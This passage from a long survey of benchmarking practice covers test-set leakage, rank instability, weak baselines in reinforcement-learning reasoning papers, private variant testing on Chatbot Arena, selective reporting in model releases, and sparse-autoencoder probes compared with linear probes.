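Koleiev and colleagues also found two leaderboard entries whose developer had apparently tuned on test data by accident. Before tuning, the program split the full dataset again at random, which put some test molecules into the validation set. After they corrected this, one entry fell from first to third on its leaderboard and the other from second to eighth.

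The researchers don't conclude that the leaderboards are worthless. MapLight, an entry that uses the same fixed set of features for every task, ranked in the top three on 17 of the 22 tasks, more than the test-tuned model did. Tuning to each test set could not easily produce such consistency. The researchers recommend hidden test sets, numbered versions of the data, and a rule that entrants submit working models instead of scores. Some of them work for Receptor.AI, and the model tuned without the test sets is their own, so they aren't neutral about its merits. They had less reason to exaggerate the test-tuned version's performance, though a large effect from test-set tuning supports their case for reform.

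### Rankings of anomaly detectors

Anomaly detection means finding unusual items in data, such as fraudulent payments. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) compared seven fairly simple algorithms on a collection of 690 datasets. They varied the choice of datasets, the metric, the hyperparameters and the seed one at a time, drawing 100 random options for each and keeping the rest fixed. For each factor, they measured the variation in ranking as the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across the options, averaged over the seven algorithms.

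Hyperparameters and the number of datasets affected the rankings most, the metric had a smaller effect, and seeds had almost none. Overall, the typical deviation was about 0.34 ranks. This is larger than the gap between neighbouring algorithms, which was about 0.25 because average ranks only ranged from 3.37 to 4.88. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, two such neighbours would swap ranks in about 30% of comparisons.

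Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the benchmark settings. Someone promoting any of these five needed to try at most eight random settings to find one in which it won. Of the other two, one came first in only one of the 1,016 settings, and the other never did. Choosing favourable settings could therefore make an algorithm look like the best only if it was already competitive.

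The choice of metric had only a small effect in anomaly detection, but it was one of the two most influential choices in the cancer-survival benchmark. This is probably because the researchers compared different metrics. Both anomaly-detection metrics measure how well an algorithm ranks unusual items above normal ones, and unlike the Brier score, neither depends on calibration.

The large effect of hyperparameters needs careful interpretation because Klüttermann and colleagues drew settings at random without tuning them. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated a full search and found much smaller differences between the results. Random settings show what can happen when nobody tunes, which is realistic in anomaly detection because users often have few or no labelled anomalies for comparing settings.

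Klüttermann and colleagues recommend testing on at least 200 datasets, which reduced the typical deviation to about 0.2 ranks in their experiments. Adding more datasets helped less and less because the variation from hyperparameters remained. They therefore also recommend reporting results under several hyperparameter settings. They expect the problem to be worse for deep learning methods, which have more hyperparameters to choose.

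## Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

A language model's score depends on how researchers test it as well as how they train it. This matters for a popular line of research that began in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it trained its R1 model. Researchers train an existing language model further with reinforcement learning and report that it has become better at mathematical reasoning.

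The training needs only problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final answer is correct. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version, the weight of a solution is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

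Most papers measure the gain from reinforcement learning by testing the model before and after training. The baseline is then the starting model, and anything that lowers its score makes the training look more effective.

### Settings that apply during a test

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to a list of probabilities. The temperature T controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With the original probabilities in the example, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token and leaves the other two with 67%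 and 33%.

Researchers must also choose the prompt format, which includes any instructions and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's). A limit on output length cuts off long solutions, often before they reach an answer. A parser then finds the answer in the text and checks whether it matches the correct one. Each of these is a hyperparameter of the evaluation and can change the score even when the model stays the same.

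*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 models. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, output limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and scores were averaged over one to 64 test runs.

They then tested nine models with 20 seeds each. The models are not retrained, so the seed affects only which tokens they draw. They reported a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the largest variation on small tests. AIME'24, taken from an American mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation for 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their later results over ten seeds, the standard deviation was at most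 9.0 points. Even a standard deviation of five points is larger than many of the gains that papers report.

Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 moved a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p moved it by up to eight. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. AIME'24 scores differed by up to eight points across five computer clusters running the same test.

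The parser can matter as much. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts succeeds. With the standard parser, the base version leads by 88.8% to 78.0%. With a parser that better recognises equivalent answers, the lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 0.8.

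An evaluation setting can also reverse a result. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on the author's own training runs, describes a trained model that scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model at temperature zero, but 23.6 points lower when both could write out long reasoning before answering.

### Gains under standard conditions

Hochlehnert and colleagues next retested published models on the same hardware and software. They chose the best temperature and top-p for each model separately, allowed long outputs where the model could handle them, and averaged results over ten seeds on the small tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar retest with 32 attempts per question. The table shows AIME'24 scores for three models that other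 teams had trained from the same small model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's worked solutions.

| Model | Published score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.7% | – |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

Open-RS3's gain nearly disappeared in the retests, where it averaged about nine correct answers out of 30, compared with 14 in its published score. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant improvement for STILL-3 or for Light-R1, a larger model. STILL-3 is a less clear case because its six-point lead on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, but it had no clear lead on the other five benchmarks. Averaging more seeds doesn't settle such a case, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

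DeepScaleR's gain held up. It led the starting model by 8.3 points on AIME'24 and by 8.0 on AIME'25, the following year's questions.

Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains on base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Oat-Zero raised the MATH-500 score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. Open Reasoner Zero raised another Qwen model from 64.6% to 83.9% and beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks. But some of these gains did not carry over to newer questions. LIMR gained ten points on AIME'24 and lost one on AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted as overfitting.

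Another possible reason is that Qwen's training data contained the older tests. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it correctly answered 58% of the MATH-500 problems but none of the AIME'25 problems.

In the 14 comparisons that Tu and colleagues list, the published score was higher than the score under standard conditions eight times and lower six times. The published score was higher in the three comparisons with the largest differences, which ranged from 8 to 16 points. Some of the published scores used different metrics, so the differences can't all be attributed to selective reporting.

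### Seven papers with low starting scores

In 2025 several papers reported that reinforcement learning worked with very little information about which answers were correct. One team trained on a single problem, and another gave out rewards at random. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular papers, including these two. It compared each paper's score for the starting model with the figure from the model's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose study Prabhu also worked on. In most of the papers the starting score was far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

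Their first case was *Spurious Rewards*, the paper by Shao and colleagues on random rewards. It reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The last column below shows each trained model's score minus the higher figure.

| What earned a reward | Published gain | Lead over a starting score of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 14 points |
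| The model's own most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | about 6 |
| An answer in the right format | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last column mixes two test setups, which a reader objected to in the comments. A more generous setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, in which case the published gains would be real. To check this, someone would have to test the starting and trained models with the same setup. The reader also thought 49% was believable, since Alibaba itself had reported only 55.4%.

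The three authors replied that Alibaba's figure was for a larger set of problems, and that two other papers had measured about 64% on MATH-500. They agreed that retesting everything would be better, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They mainly argued that if better test settings can raise the score, a gain from training need not mean better reasoning. The reader concluded that the seven papers gave insufficient evidence for their claims, which is weaker than saying the claims were false. That conclusion seems right for any paper whose trained model nobody has retested.

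One of the seven papers contains experiments that help to answer the objection. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. They tested several alternatives in the same setup, with these results on MATH-500:

| Treatment of the starting model | Score |
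|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Worked example of the sail problem added to the prompt, no training | 59.0% |
| Training that rewards any answer the parser can read | 65.4% |
| Training that rewards the correct answer | 72.8% |

Rewarding answers for being readable, whether or not they were correct, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained. With a larger model, adding the example to the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, compared with 79.2% after training. Much of the gain therefore came from getting the model to respond in the expected way.

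However, the parser was not simply missing correct answers. At first, only about 60% of the small model's responses put the answer in a box as instructed, but a second language model that judged the same responses and ignored the box gave almost the same score, 35.8%. Most of the responses without a box must therefore have lacked a correct answer too. Rewarding correct answers also added 7.4 points over rewarding the format alone. Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers reported the training step with the best average on the test benchmarks, and the untrained model had no steps to choose from.

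*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests the effect of the prompt format more directly. The Qwen base models scored much worse with the official chat template than without it. Reinforcement learning mostly just raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score with the template to what the untrained model achieved without it.

The trained model was trained on the test format, and the starting model may need a different one, so using identical settings before and after training is not enough for a fair comparison. Similarly, a shared learning rate was not enough to compare the LoRA variants fairly.

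### How many runs a small gain needs

Even with the best settings, luck can produce a gain of a few points. Verma's guide calculates how many training runs per method are necessary to rule this out. If the scores of separate runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The usual 5% significance test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of observing that much, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting Δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

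n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

Verma's own runs had a standard deviation of about five points, which gives the following numbers:

| True gain | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. At this spread, three seeds per method, the minimum that Tu and colleagues ask for, would be enough to detect only gains of about 11 points or more. A gain of five points gives the better method a probability of outperforming of about 76% in a single-run comparison.

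Verma warns that σ must be the spread between independent training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues instead measured the spread when one trained model repeats a test. Testing a model 100 times gives a precise score for that model but doesn't show whether its training went unusually well.

Repeated testing still helps, because it removes one source of noise. If the training varies with standard deviation σ₁ and a single test with σ₂, the average of k tests per trained model has variance

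σ² = σ₁² + σ₂²/k.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of two points between training runs (σ₁) and five points between repeated tests of the same model (σ₂). Establishing a two-point gain then takes 114 training runs per method if each model is tested once, but only 22 if each is tested 16 times. Testing usually takes much less compute than training. Using more questions or averaging over several benchmarks also reduces the variation in scores.

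### A baseline weakened by software

A baseline can also be weak because of a fault in the code. Reasoning models are usually trained first with supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate worked solutions, and then with reinforcement learning. Several recent papers proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results than the standard order. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these papers had compared their methods with a faulty implementation of supervised fine-tuning.

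The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a popular library for training large models. To save memory, programs often split a batch of examples into smaller pieces and add up their gradients before changing the parameters. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the gradient from the first piece and dropped the rest without warning. The bug dated from September 2024.

The second fault was in how the training program OpenRLHF averaged the loss. It averaged within each piece and then across pieces of different lengths. If one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second.

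| Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Both faults present | 48.3% |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4% |
| Both corrected | 54.0% |
| Separate program without either fault | 53.8% |

The last two rows agree, which is good evidence that the corrections were complete. In the original experiments, the mixed methods ran in the separate program, so the DeepSpeed fault affected only their baseline. The baseline for one of these methods, SRFT, was also badly tuned. It used a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers and a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced the baseline, these settings alone lowered its score from 53.8% to 48.3%.

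With the faults corrected, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six maths benchmarks, 3.8 points more than the best mixed method. On Meta's general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 43.7% and the best mixed method scored 21.5%. The standard recipe's results come from three complete training runs, which were enough to measure its performance precisely because the standard deviation of the six-benchmark average was 0.3 points for Qwen.

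The scores for the mixed methods are less certain. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five, once each, and copied the other scores from the original papers, which had used a simpler prompt for Llama. They also didn't try a mixed method after proper supervised fine-tuning, where it might still help. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, SRFT's published average was 2.6 points higher than the standard recipe's.

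Ordinary reinforcement learning did well in this study. After correct supervised fine-tuning, it added 4.8 points for Qwen and 9.8 for Llama.

### When surprising rewards work

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined when the surprising claims hold. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and on logic puzzles, with correct, random and deliberately wrong rewards. The table shows three of their benchmarks. Operation contains problems with newly defined mathematical operations, and SynLogic contains artificial logic puzzles.

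| Model and benchmark | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

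Random and wrong rewards helped mainly on tasks where the model already often found the right answer at least once in several attempts. Training on one example followed the same pattern, taking Qwen to 65.2% on MATH-500 but leaving it at 0.8% on SynLogic. Training only on mistakes, another surprising method, gave 68.7% on MATH-500 and 1.5% on SynLogic.

Wu and colleagues argue that leaked test questions can't be the main explanation. Neither model could complete a truncated Operation question word for word, which suggests that they hadn't seen the questions before. Random rewards still improved both models' scores on these questions.

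A weak baseline may still explain the gain from random rewards in Wu and colleagues' study. They measured 40.8% for the untrained Qwen model on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Training with random rewards raised the score only to 57.5%, still below Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure for the untrained model. If a model can already solve the problems but scores badly because of the test settings, almost any training that improves its responses will raise its score, but better formatting won't help with problems it can't solve. This would produce much the same pattern that Wu and colleagues found.

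However, it can't explain the gain from correct rewards on SynLogic, which raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%. Rewarding only the format of its answers left the score at 1.5%.

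## Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Most researchers who trained reasoning models also tested them, under settings they had chosen. On Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, visitors rather than developers write the questions and judge competing answers, without knowing which models produced them. By early 2025 its ranking of language models was the most influential, and companies such as Google and OpenAI sometimes replaced each other in first place within days. The site's operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

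### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side. The visitor votes for one of the answers, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

A plain win rate would flatter a model that met weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a method for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

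P = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The operators find the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, which also lets them rank models that never met but had opponents in common. They then convert each strength into a rating, R = 1000 + (400/ln 10)β. In terms of ratings, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

The expected win rate depends only on the gap between the two ratings. If a model is 50 points ahead, 10^(−50/400) is 0.75, so it should win 1/1.75, or 57%, of its decided votes. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%.

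Ratings based on fewer votes are noisier. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes.

### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

Developers could also test unreleased models on the site under code names. The site published a model's score only if the developer released the model, so a company could test many variants and release the one with the highest rating.

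In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how often this happened. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 pairings from the site and ask the models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard they counted 27 private variants from Meta, all before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

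The counts are approximate because a model's answer about who trained it can be wrong. The period fell just before a major Meta release, so it may make Meta look unusual when other companies do the same before their own releases. The team was not neutral, since several members worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the audit began after they noticed that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

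The scores from Meta's private tests are not public, so the audit can't show how much Meta gained. But the Llama 4 model Meta entered on the public leaderboard was not the downloadable version. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten their rules.

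### Lucky variants and popular variants

The best of many private variants may get a high rating because it happened to draw favorable voters, or because voters really prefer it to the others.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to measure the effect of luck alone. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. A developer could still have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one.

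They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so luck alone would rarely produce it. We can't estimate how much variants usually differ from only two versions of one model.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice with variants whose true ratings differed. Testing 20 variants and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because only the weaker developer could test several variants. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and that figure still appears in one of the paper's summaries.

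These gains depend heavily on how much the variants truly differ, which the researchers had to assume. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the table uses the expected maximum of normal draws to split the winner's lead over the average variant into luck and real preference.

| Standard deviation of true ratings | Winner's expected lead | Due to luck | Due to real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 14 points | 14 | 0 |
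| 10 points | 27 points | 8 | 19 |
| 20 points | 47 points | 4 | 43 |

As the variants become more different, the lead grows but luck contributes less to it. Singh and colleagues give somewhat higher totals, 17.7 points for identical variants and about 56 for a standard deviation of 20, because they used an approximation that overstates the maximum of 50 draws.

### Unequal access to users' prompts

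Developers also learn from the site what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. The two companies received more because they tested more variants and because the site showed their models more often and retired fewer of them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

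To see whether such data helps, the team fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training examples. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another language model as the judge.

| Share of training examples from the site | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
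| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. This suggests that a developer can train a model to suit the site's users without making it better at everything else. The experiment doesn't show that any company did so.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several of these findings. It objects most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between variants. LMArena calculates that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. This is close to the 14 points in the table for identical variants, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds but disagree about how much variants really differ. LMArena was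 in a good position to estimate that spread, since its *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests, but the response gives no estimate.

LMArena also objected to a statement that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues counted models with an open-source licence separately from downloadable models with more restrictive licences. The two groups together make up 38.6% in the published paper.

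The sides also disagreed about whether the testing policy was secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. The passage from those rules quoted in Willison (2024) lets developers test unreleased models anonymously but doesn't specify how many variants they may test. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules were unclear about this.

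LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But this right may be of little use to a small laboratory that can't afford to train 27 variants. LMArena also noted that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so a doubled win rate there is weak evidence of the gain on the real leaderboard.

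Singh and colleagues repeated their main findings when they presented the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

### What new votes can correct

LMArena's main defence was that any advantage from selection soon disappears, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. This is true of the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Suppose the winner of 50 identical variants has a rating 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. If the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones reduce the error to 11 × 3,000/5,000 = 6.6 points, and 30,000 new ones reduce it to one point. Discarding the old votes would remove the error immediately, although the rating would be less precise at first.

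However, new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from real preference. If a developer picks the variant the site's visitors like most, new visitors with similar tastes will like it too. In the last row of the table, 43 of the 47 points would remain however many votes came in. A lead from unequal tuning also remains after retesting, for the same reason.

LMArena accepts that these gains last and considers them a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the developer releases the same model and users want what the site's visitors want. But a rival that tested only one variant might have scored as high if it had tested 50, so the winner's lead is poor evidence that its developer has better methods.

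The visitors' tastes may also differ from those of other users. Singh and colleagues note that many visitors are software developers and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many tasks with long documents. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company choosing a model to summarise contracts would learn little from a variant's popularity on the site.

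Other researchers have proposed ways to correct for luck. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes requiring developers to rank their own models and using these rankings to correct the ratings, so that submitting a second copy of a model brings almost no advantage. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects leaderboard scores for the winner's curse and groups models into tiers when the data can't separate them. Neither approach prevents a developer from choosing the variant that voters truly prefer.

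### The rules in 2026

The operators have changed some of the rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 they have marked an anonymously tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release. In their 2025 reply, they had planned to use this label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

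Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants, with no stated limit beyond the site's capacity. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, and they receive its results privately. Once the site begins testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and the site will publish the score. The operators also share test conversations with developers to help them improve their models. They now keep a public list of retired models, which addresses one of the audit's complaints.

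Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, the operators remove the model until they can test it again. The April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), already included this requirement.

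Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish the score of every variant, including those that developers never release, and to set a limit such as three variants per developer at a time. The 2026 rules do neither. Even publishing just the number of variants tested for each entry would let readers estimate how much of its score might be luck.

The operators could also rate a released model using only new votes. They did something similar in July 2026, when they recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. They gave no reason in the changelog.

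### Which scores appear in a release announcement

Developers can withhold a result they dislike on an ordinary benchmark without any special rule. When companies release a language model, they usually publish a table of scores and choose which benchmarks to include. This allows outcome reporting bias, a risk that *GardenBench* (2026) also points out.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) counted the public coding benchmarks in 39 model releases by six companies between October 2025 and October 2026. There were 26 altogether, but the average release included only four or five.

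| Benchmark | Releases that reported it, out of 39 | Companies, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 34 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSWE | 18 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 3 |

Fourteen other benchmarks each appeared in only one company's releases, and eight of them appeared in a single release. Readers could compare all six companies on only three benchmarks, and many releases omitted even those.

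The count doesn't show that the companies hid bad scores. Some benchmarks didn't exist when the earlier models came out, and others had become too easy. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 97% by September 2026, so dropping it was reasonable. The count also merges different versions of a benchmark, which may not be comparable, so it probably makes the companies' choices look more alike than they were.

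*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) encountered the same uncertainty. Two Indian models, Param2 and Krutrim-2, had no published score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the developers never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result.

Omitting the test settings causes a different problem. Temperature, prompt format and output length can all change a score, so a developer can choose favourable settings, and a reader who doesn't know them can't repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce them. Where both a developer and an outside organisation had published a result, the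 outside organisations reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers reported 0.0%.

They also found that for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. In the few cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. These cases may not be typical, since people are more likely to retest popular models or suspicious scores. Different settings could also explain much of the disagreement without any selective reporting. The figures come from a shared database, which may lack some settings that developers published elsewhere.

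Independent tests often come too late to influence a model's reception. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for the leading models come from their developers, and that outside checks follow weeks or months later. Developers' choices can also affect which benchmarks other researchers study. For part of its sample, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took benchmarks that appeared in at least two of five recent release reports, assuming that these were important evidence of ability. But several companies might also choose the same benchmark because it makes all their models look good.

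*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities separately from nine benchmarks that developers had probably optimised their models for and ten that they probably hadn't. If developers were gaming the first group or reporting its scores selectively, models should look more capable there, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a modest effect. It might also miss a large one if every developer gained about equally, because the first group would then just look easier.

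## Interpretability tools and an ethics benchmark in AI safety research

Misleading comparisons in AI safety research can lead developers to rely on a monitor whose accuracy researchers have overstated, and so miss attacks. They can also lead developers to drop a useful tool because someone tested it with poor settings. Both concerns have come up with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for interpreting a language model's internal activity.

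### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A common explanation is that the model represents far more than 2,304 concepts, each as a direction (a pattern across the whole list), and adds the patterns of the concepts that are present.

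An SAE tries to undo this addition. It is a small network that turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths zⱼ, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ.

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero zⱼ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose x = (3, 3) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It could use the first two directions with a strength of 3 each, or the third alone. Both options rebuild x perfectly, but the second term is smaller for the third direction alone because it uses only one feature.

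Researchers train the SAE without specifying which concepts it should find. A language model then labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. To detect a concept, researchers check whether the feature with that label is active. To steer the model being studied towards the concept, they raise the feature's strength while the model generates text. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to steer a model's answers towards the bridge.

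### Detecting concepts in 113 datasets

The obvious baseline for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression trained directly on labelled activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with baselines on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, mainly using activations from Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The five baselines included logistic regression on the raw activations and a small neural network, and each was tested with ten hyperparameter settings.

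For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, first choosing only among the baselines and then with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a method can lower the average test score if that method sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

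The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful features should be harder to overfit. But SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with wrong labels. They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" example scores above a random "no" example. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64.

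Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and had treated the raw activations for the baseline in the same way. That suits SAE features, but it works poorly on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried several pairings on a sample of 60 datasets:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
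|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
| Highest value in the text | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and a probe that learns which tokens matter | 8.7% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from only about half a dozen datasets, but most of the apparent gain in the second row disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked" by promising results that vanished whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

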